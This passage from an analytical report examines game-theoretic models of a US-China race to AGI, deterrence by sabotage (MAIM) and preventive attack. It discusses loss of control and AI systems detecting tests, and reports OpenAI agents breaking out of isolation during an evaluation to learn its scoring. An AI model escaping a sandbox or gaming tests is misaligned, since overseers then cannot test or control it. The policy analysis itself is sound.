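Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. In his model of the United States and China, the equilibrium of a single round is mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only in the last version of the model, where risks such as misuse and loss of control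 accumulate. Repetition is therefore not enough by itself, and it helps in the RAND model because patient countries gain from waiting.

### If the rival is already racing

In an argument about what he calls the "suicide region", Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts at a later point, when both countries are racing and each has to decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of AGI, I the investment needed to deploy it, π the chance that it stays under control, and D the cost of catastrophe to each country. If the winner takes everything, the two can expect

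Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The same catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 200. Leading beats following if AGI is worth more than 20, but a country can expect to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than 220. The suicide region is the range between these two values. If AGI is worth 100, for example, the leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100, so both rush to deploy AGI even though they expect it to harm them. Doubling D to 400 raises the top of the region to 420 and leaves the bottom at 20. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more races irrational without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't launch can expect to survive, so the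 prospect of a more destructive war does discourage a first strike.

The same cancellation happens in RAND's table, where joining the race against an accelerating rival is better by 1.6 whatever the value of c. The two models differ mainly in whether the rival has already made its choice. Suppose instead that the rival might wait too, and that if both countries wait, nobody deploys and neither loses anything. With AGI worth 100 and D at 200, waiting is better if the rival is more than 40% likely to wait. With D at 400, the threshold falls to 20%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter racing when there is a real chance that the rival will wait. Tan's result fits the last weeks of a hard takeoff better than the years before it, when governments still have time to find out what their rivals intend.

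Tan also shows how fear of catastrophe can speed up a race. A government may believe that its own AGI has a 50% chance of staying under control and its rival's only 40%. When D is 200, deploying first is then worth an extra 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the investment of 10, so the government would deploy even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The premium grows with D, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to race. Both sides may also believe they are more careful than the other, in which case at least one of them would be wrong.

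One remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D at 200, that share would have to be almost 48% to eliminate the suicide region. A country that expected to win seems very unlikely to agree to this, but it might agree earlier, before it knew who would be ahead.

### Leaders and followers

Rivals rarely start out equally capable. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), allowed for differences in ability between teams that trade safety for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit it with showing that teams skimp on safety under competitive pressure, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse. Teams are most tempted to skimp when they are almost level. But in that model a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst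 enemy, so teams have little reason to hold back.

Roussel and colleagues remove that limit. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that "pauses" goes more slowly but has none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of a safe win. Their formulas give the following results if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about who would win:

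| Starting position | Cost at which the leader holds back | Cost at which the follower holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level, rival also holds back | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Level, rival races | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Leader has an 88% chance at equal pace, rival also holds back | Any | 3.6 |
| Leader has an 88% chance at equal pace, rival races | 1.4 | 16.4 |

When the two countries are evenly matched, mutual restraint is stable only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, restraint still depends on trust, because each country would race if the other did.

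A large lead changes this. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader's chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe drops from 15% to less than 6%. The leader may well accept that trade. The follower is harder to persuade because it has little to lose by racing. If the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races.

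This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a country with a healthy lead can take the time to be careful. It also suggests that such a country gains little from racing. A smaller prize for the winner would make restraint easier too. When the countries are level, cutting the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. A hard takeoff would make restraint harder if it left the loser with nothing.

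The model's weakest assumption is that if the countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and it is certain to be safe. In a real moratorium, nobody would build it. If careful development also had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the benefit of pausing would be much smaller. The 15% figure for racing is also uncertain, since it comes from surveys of what AI researchers expect.

### How a race could defeat itself

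Most of these models treat the value of winning as given. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether anybody would win. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

If the United States believes that it can't allow China to get superintelligence first, China has just as much reason to stop an American project. China wouldn't do so if it hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to hide the project, but data centres, electricity use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. China might hold back if it expected to win, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.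 It might also hold back if it could steal the results, but that would erase the American lead, and preventing the theft would give China more reason to consider an attack.

Even if a project survived its rivals, a superintelligence able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. If it did obey orders, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Racing to protect democracy from China could therefore make a coup in the United States much easier.

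Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in RAND's model. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too, compared with 80% in RAND's example with c = 2. So people who agree that the race is a trust dilemma can still disagree about whether restraint is wise. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

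Another example shows that a small change in beliefs can reverse the decision to race. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will escape control. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds one, even though this risks everyone's survival. It would hold back if its estimate of China's chance fell below 10%.

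The trap applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. A government that expects a modest first-mover advantage can try to stay ahead without having to believe that its rivals will be desperate to stop it. But it also has much less reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the winner would dominate. They warn of three risks: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that starts the race. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides may expect to win a conflict. Hackers might also have compromised one side's systems without its knowledge, and automated weapons would leave leaders less time to discover a mistake.

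They also doubt that the two superpowers are fully racing yet. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they find little evidence that China is racing, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, such as by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. If they are right, an American sprint could turn China into the rival it was meant to defeat. In the RAND example with c = 2, that would lower each country's payoff from 6 to 4.

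### Why a fast takeoff is harder to control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but argue that it is more likely in the kind of takeoff that would give one country a decisive advantage. To provide that advantage, a system would have to be stronger than every other AI system and every army, and it could probably get that far ahead only if its capability rose extremely quickly. If its capability rose slowly, rivals would see it coming, and many of the gains would spread abroad.

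Developers facing a fast takeoff would have to rely on safety methods they had tried only on much weaker systems. Suppose a thorough safety test takes two months. If capability doubles every year, the developer's newest system is about 12% more capable by the end of the test. If capability doubles every month, it is four times as capable, and the test results apply to an obsolete system. The developer could pause for each test, but in a race it would fall behind its rivals every time.

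Passing a test may not prove much, because AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

AI could speed up safety research as well. If it sped up safety and capability research equally, developers would have less calendar time but could do as much safety work for each step in capability. However, progress in capability is often easy to score, while someone has to judge whether a system is trustworthy or only appears to be. People would make this judgement slowly, and a developer that left it to AI would already need to trust that AI.

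Rendall and colleagues expect a race to move money and researchers away from safety, and to make companies and governments more secretive, so that fewer outsiders could find their mistakes. Rivals would also find it harder to cooperate on safety. When several developers could each deploy a dangerous system, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. If five developers judged independently, and each had a 90% chance of recognising that a system was too dangerous to deploy, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one deployed it.

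There is already some evidence of this pressure. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine them. Brundage accepts that better testing explains part of the change, but thinks that if it explained all of it, companies would have fixed more known problems before release.

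### The case for going fast

A country that holds back while its rival races does very badly. In the RAND example with c = 2, its payoff is 2.4 instead of the 4 it would get by racing, and it still suffers the catastrophe. A hard takeoff would leave it almost no time to change its mind. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China." The institute pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence.

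A country can also race for the sake of safety. If it really is more careful than its rival, its victory may be the safer outcome, and a lead would give it more time for safety research. If a takeoff would last 12 months at full speed and the leader is seven months ahead, it could take 19 months and still finish at the same time as its rival. Aschenbrenner recommends getting ahead partly to gain this extra time.

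Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on too much going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without a fight, and then either accept an American safety regime or lose its government without intolerable harm. The United States would also have to want to use up its lead on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The leader would have a strong reason not to give up an advantage it had taken so many risks to gain.

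The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend to do with it. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A shorter and more open race would leave less time for states to misjudge each other. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival might react to sanctions or a blockade, which might prevent misunderstandings.

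In the next chapter, Brundage treats speed itself as the danger. He fears, among other crises, a "flash war" in which opposing automated systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting spreads before anyone can stop it. The nuclear powers took many years to develop hotlines, arms talks and a shared understanding of deterrence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

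They disagree partly about whether danger depends more on the length of the race or on its pace. If an uncertain period carried a 2% risk of war each year, the risk over 15 years would be 26%. A two-year race would be safer unless speed raised the annual risk above 14%. Nobody knows the actual annual risk in either case, but Kreps could be right even if a fast race were several times as dangerous each year.

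Kreps's argument doesn't transfer easily to a hard takeoff. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and assumes that governments and companies can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs. A company in the middle of a takeoff would have good reasons to keep its best models secret. Rivals might then face a very short period of much greater uncertainty. Kreps admits that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. The case for speed is therefore strongest when the race is short and rivals can see one another's progress, but a hard takeoff seems likely to meet only the first condition.

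### What the models leave out

In the RAND model, both countries bear the same cost c whether one of them races or both do. The result changes if two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose one racer creates a cost of 2 and two racers create a cost of 4. A country facing a rival that races would get 2 by joining in and 2.4 by holding back. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Tan's cancellation would also fail, because it requires that joining the race adds nothing to the danger. How much danger a second racer adds is an empirical question. It might add little if the leader was already taking every possible shortcut, but a great deal if the leader was taking them only because someone was close behind.

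The models also treat each country as one decision-maker. In the United States, several companies set much of the pace, and each would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe but keep much of the profit from coming first. Presidents may care more about the next election than about a danger that might appear later. More competitors generally make restraint harder, according to Roussel and colleagues. A race between two governments could therefore continue even if both would prefer to stop.

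Copying could make racing less attractive. If a follower can adopt the leader's technology cheaply, second place is worth almost as much as first, and might even be worth more because the leader has already borne the losses from mistakes. A small accident could also provoke a public backlash that slows the country that rushed. Most of the models end when somebody develops AGI or superintelligence, but the loser might then build its own, perhaps with even less care, so a safe victory might not end the danger.

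All the results depend on leaders' estimates of the prize and the catastrophe, which can differ between countries. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes warnings from researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But a president can take the danger seriously and still believe that the rival won't stop, and in that case racing is the rational choice under the models.

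In all of these games except Root's, a country can also decide only how to run its own AI programme. A country that expected to lose might instead try to stop the leader.

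## Would a rival attack to stop a takeoff?

Political scientists explain preventive attacks mainly by how quickly power is shifting. A rising state can offer its rival a good deal to keep the peace, but nothing forces it to honour the deal once it is much stronger.

Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 a year and value each year's benefit 10% less than the previous year's, so the whole future is worth 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now. The winner would take everything and each side would lose 1 from the fighting, so war is worth 5 to the declining state. If its chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year, the rising state can keep the peace by letting it have all of this year's benefit. The declining state gets 1 now and could still fight next year for an expected 4.5, which is worth 4.05 today, so peace is worth 5.05, slightly more than war.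 Similar offers can keep the peace until the chance is down to 10%. But if the chance falls to 10% within a single year, fighting next year would be worth nothing. Peace is then worth only 1, so the declining state attacks now.

A soft takeoff resembles the gradual decline, and a hard takeoff resembles the sudden one. Nuclear weapons change the result by increasing the losses from war. If each side lost 6 by fighting, war now would be worth nothing to the declining state, and it would do better to accept even the sudden decline.

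Rendall and colleagues note that states have started wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, political scientist Karl Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because peace looked even worse. Attacks on weapons programmes have usually been much smaller. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

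Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI was clearly in an intelligence explosion. Aerial photographs showed American leaders the missiles in 1962, but they would not reveal an intelligence explosion, because the data centre would look like any other busy one.

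In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then listed dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies as targets. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI can sometimes count as a military target under the laws of war. However, Iran was already fighting and was not trying to keep anyone from reaching AGI.

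### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would dare bid for AI dominance, because its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished.

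The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human help. In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger. Rivals would start with espionage, to find out what the project was doing, and then choose from a ladder of attacks. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists what China might do to American AI, from the least severe to the most:

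1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on the same kinds of target.
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the country.

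Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would deter because frontier AI is easy to damage. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it needs to compete.

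MAIM depends on pre-emption, whereas mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff its name recalls, depends on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who did it.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25%. A six-month delay would almost cancel a seven-month lead if China kept working in the meantime. The United States would then have a strong reason to sabotage Chinese projects in return.

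### Knowing when to strike

A rival would have to know that a takeoff had started. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that governments could know this reliably enough to justify starting a war. In a later RAND essay, Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

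Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway. Delaney agrees that American companies probably couldn't stop China from following their technical progress. But he notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could misinterpret accurate information. Even with broad access to Anthropic, METR could estimate the company's recent acceleration only within a wide range.

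Even with good intelligence, most alarms would be false, because takeoffs are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a takeoff starts in any given month, and that a spy agency detects 90% of takeoffs but raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real. Over two years without a takeoff, the agency would have a 71% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

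Both sides would also need to know which actions would provoke an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. Nobody should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, rivals must be able to monitor it, and they must be able to communicate it clearly. Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research is a poor red line on all three counts:

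- It comes too late. A project that has crossed it may be very close to a decisive advantage.
- A developer can approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Defence analysts call this salami slicing.
- Progress is general. A model that a company trains to write better software will probably also be better at AI research.
- Developers can add abilities after training, by giving a finished model better tools, and can't always predict the result themselves.

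OpenAI's agents can complete a steadily rising share of research tasks without help, which illustrates the second problem. It is hard to say what share would justify a cyberattack, let alone a missile strike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat isn't credible unless a state can detect violations, and it would need the inspections to detect them.

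Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia can't be sure which incursions would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, and that it would probably be bolder if it knew that no incursion would.

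A vague threat may well make the leader more cautious, but it helps the attacker less, because the attacker eventually has to decide when to strike. A government watching a foreign laboratory might have only a rising curve and some intercepted messages to go on, which are much less clear signs of danger than the collapse of its own power grid.

### Why a hard takeoff strains the scheme most

Faster growth gives the rival a stronger motive to attack and less time to do it. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and could protect its projects against any attack once its AI's capability had doubled six times since the takeoff began. The rival recognises the takeoff after two doublings, then needs four months to decide whether to attack and to prepare.

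| Capability doubles every | Leader's eventual advantage | Time until the leader is safe | Time left for an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.5× | 72 months | 44 months |
| 3 months | 5× | 18 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 128× | 6 months | None |
| Half a month | 16,384× | 3 months | None, by two months |

The 64-fold threshold and the four-month delay are invented, and growth would not stay exponential forever, but the pattern holds for any fixed threshold and delay. The rival has little reason to attack in the slowest case, although it has years to do so, and an overwhelming reason in the two fastest cases, when it cannot prepare in time.

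MAIM therefore works best at intermediate speeds. Delaney agrees, and thinks a takeoff over months or years would probably leave China time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall in that range. They are probably right, but the range is too wide to establish whether a rival would have enough time. A two-year takeoff would leave time for several rounds of sabotage and negotiation, while a three-month one might be over before a government had agreed on how to interpret its intelligence.

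A state that expected no usable warning would have to prepare its attack in advance, or strike at early signs such as the construction of a very large data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states towards "early or miscalculated escalation".

Abecassis would move the red line much further back, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But this line would forbid things that companies do every day and delay other benefits of advanced AI. States might accept it if they had agreed to it beforehand. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly allows narrowly targeted airstrikes on forbidden projects as a last resort,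 after diplomacy has failed.

### How much damage would be enough?

A country with many data centres can lose some and continue its research. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Under the earlier assumption about duplicated effort (λ = 0.5), destroying half of a country's computing power would slow its research by only 29%. China would have to destroy eight-ninths of American computing power to cancel the ninefold American advantage.

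An attacker could do better by targeting only the company in a takeoff, but destroying its chips would not destroy its model if copies of the weights were stored elsewhere. MIRI doubts that subtler methods would stop a project either. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from the last undamaged version. The Stuxnet worm damaged perhaps 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in different types and are run by different operators, who could switch off the power. In war games that Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them.

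Sabotage might do more damage by destroying trust. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely say that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for weapons or military planning, the uses that would provide most of its advantage. Checking a huge model for a flaw that may not exist could take a long time.

Delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is very large. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, and finishing it will cost 10. Even if sabotage has an 80% chance of ruining the project, the leader's expected gain from trying is 10. It should give up only if that chance is above 90%. Rehman and colleagues similarly object that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

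To deter a determined leader, a rival would therefore have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on the leader's wider economy or armed forces. MIRI considers this kind of deterrence much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid provoking an attack. A leader that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions.

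### Retaliation

An attacker would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Missile strikes would be even more dangerous. China's intercontinental missiles normally carry nuclear warheads, so American commanders would have minutes to guess whether the ones approaching their data centres were nuclear.

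One Chinese reaction suggests how China might respond to an American strike. After the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to plan how to stop China from reaching AGI first, one of its researchers discussed strikes on Chinese data centres. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Hu Xijin replied that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and hit back at targets on American soil. Hu, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, doesn't speak for the Chinese government. He said he wanted to deter an attack by making its consequences obvious.

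Hacking or infiltrating a laboratory is less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories became very hard to hack or infiltrate, only missile strikes would be left. So a supporter of MAIM might want American laboratories to stay somewhat vulnerable. Delaney says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, and should want data centres in remote places where a strike would kill fewer people. But a laboratory that is easy to sabotage is also easy for criminals, terrorists and rival states to steal from.

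Critics and supporters disagree about whether MAIM would add to the danger of attack or only manage a danger that already exists. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about the proposal are really complaints about racing to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make the attacks more predictable. Mazarr thinks the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. The nuclear balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

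Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the temptation to attack doesn't depend on their proposal. The proposal still matters if it leads states to prepare attacks they otherwise wouldn't, since a plan for a quick strike is most useful to a government with no time to check whether its alarm is real. On present evidence, covert sabotage seems fairly likely if a takeoff becomes visible, and open strikes on a nuclear power's territory seem unlikely. Covert sabotage mostly causes delay, which would matter a great deal in a takeoff lasting two years and much less in one lasting two months.

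### When a preventive attack is most likely

MAIM's supporters and critics mostly imagine a follower attacking the leader. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, is the most detailed study of the question. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, which means the leader may be more likely to attack than the follower.

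Their framework, which they first set out as Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the study:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

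The risk of an attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first-mover advantage to last. These expectations closely match a hard takeoff. Slow diffusion lowers the risk, because a state that is behind still has time to catch up.

The other variables help explain why war remains unlikely. Between China and the United States, an attack would probably succeed only partly and could lead to a war that destroys cities in both countries. In the bargaining example, this corresponds to a war that costs 6 rather than 1. Leaders "might roll the iron dice", as Burdette and Demelash write, but only if they believed that they faced destruction anyway and that they could use force without starting a general war.

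A leader that already had AGI would be better placed to attack than a follower, which would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a guess. The leader would know that its own system worked, could use it to plan and carry out cyberattacks, and would face a weaker target. It would also have a strong motive, because a lead of seven months doesn't last unless something holds the follower back.

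Followers also have alternatives to attacking. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. In that case, an attack would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Mazarr writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts don't expect a sudden moment of strategic defeat.

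Russia has fewer alternatives. It has a large nuclear arsenal but no comparable AI industry, so it can't expect to catch up by quickly following the leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller starts from the fact that deterrence usually works. States have plenty of grievances but rarely go to war with each other. An AI arms race would lead to an attack only if leaders both wanted to stop a rival and decided that force was a good way to do it. He sorts the ways of changing that decision into three approaches.

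The first is denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can hide its AI facilities, defend them, harden them and build spares, or preemptively damage the enemy's ability to attack. Most of these measures are expensive, and the country has to pay for them before it knows whether anyone will attack. They may also slow its AI research. An attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, such as a chip factory, a power line or an employee.

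Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. Nuclear weapons probably deter a massive attack on a country's AI industry, but not every small or deniable one. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not work either, since a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The threatened punishment must also be harsher if the attacker might stay anonymous. If an attacker sees only a 20% chance that its victim will identify it, the punishment has to outweigh the attacker's gain by at least five to one.

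Reassurance makes peace more attractive to the rival. The leader could share technology, let others inspect its projects, or deliberately leave its own AI industry open to attack, so that rivals know they can still punish it later. Mueller doubts that this would be easy, because suspicious rivals pay more attention to actions than to promises, and the American AI industry is so large and spread out that it would be difficult to make it convincingly vulnerable. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government. But a government with a decisive advantage could presumably change the instructions, so the promise has the same weakness as the rising state's offer in the bargaining example.

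A country has to choose between some of these measures, because it can't both harden its data centres and leave them vulnerable. The MAIM proposal would keep them vulnerable, at least enough that hardening doesn't look like a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that nobody can gain much by attacking it. Resilience seems the better choice if the country achieves it well before a takeoff. If the leader starts burying its data centres during one, its rivals may decide that they have to attack before the work is finished.

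Because leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its true capabilities, Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is nervous. However, he admits that the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that need to impress investors. Anthropic included the warning about accelerating progress in its share filing for investors, which officials in Beijing can also read.

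Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that advanced AI will change everything may make a preventive attack more likely, but saying little will leave leaders unprepared. Mueller's advice doesn't fully resolve this, because playing down a danger that turned out to be real would also leave governments less time to negotiate.

### Taiwan

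Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

The race could hasten or delay a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If Chinese leaders expected AGI to give American forces an unbeatable advantage within a few years, they might decide to take Taiwan while they still could. If they expected China to follow closely and to overtake the United States in using AI, they would have a reason to wait. A blockade or an invasion could also cut off the chips that American AI companies depend on, without China striking the United States itself. China would lose Taiwanese chips as well, but export controls already deny it many of the best ones.

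A war between the United States and China that began over Taiwan could also spread to their AI industries. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or put pressure on its government. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting. Each would also find it harder to tell an attempt to stop its AI development from an ordinary act of war.

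Cutting off the supply of new chips would do little to stop a hard takeoff that had already begun, because a software intelligence explosion runs on chips already installed. If the leader had expected to double its computing power over the next year and instead received no new chips, then with λ at 0.5 its research would be about 29% slower than planned by the end of that year, and less affected before then. To make a large difference, China would have to cut off the supply years before the takeoff, when it would have the least evidence that one was coming.

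## How have governments reacted, in exercises and in practice?

No government has faced a hard takeoff, so evidence about how one might react comes from crisis exercises and from policies governments have adopted in calmer conditions. RAND created its "Day After AGI" series to find out what American officials would want to know and have ready in such a crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of RAND's exercises. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive intelligence reports about an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they recommend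 another. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with different groups. Girven, who writes for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios.

### Two Moonshots and a robot insurgency

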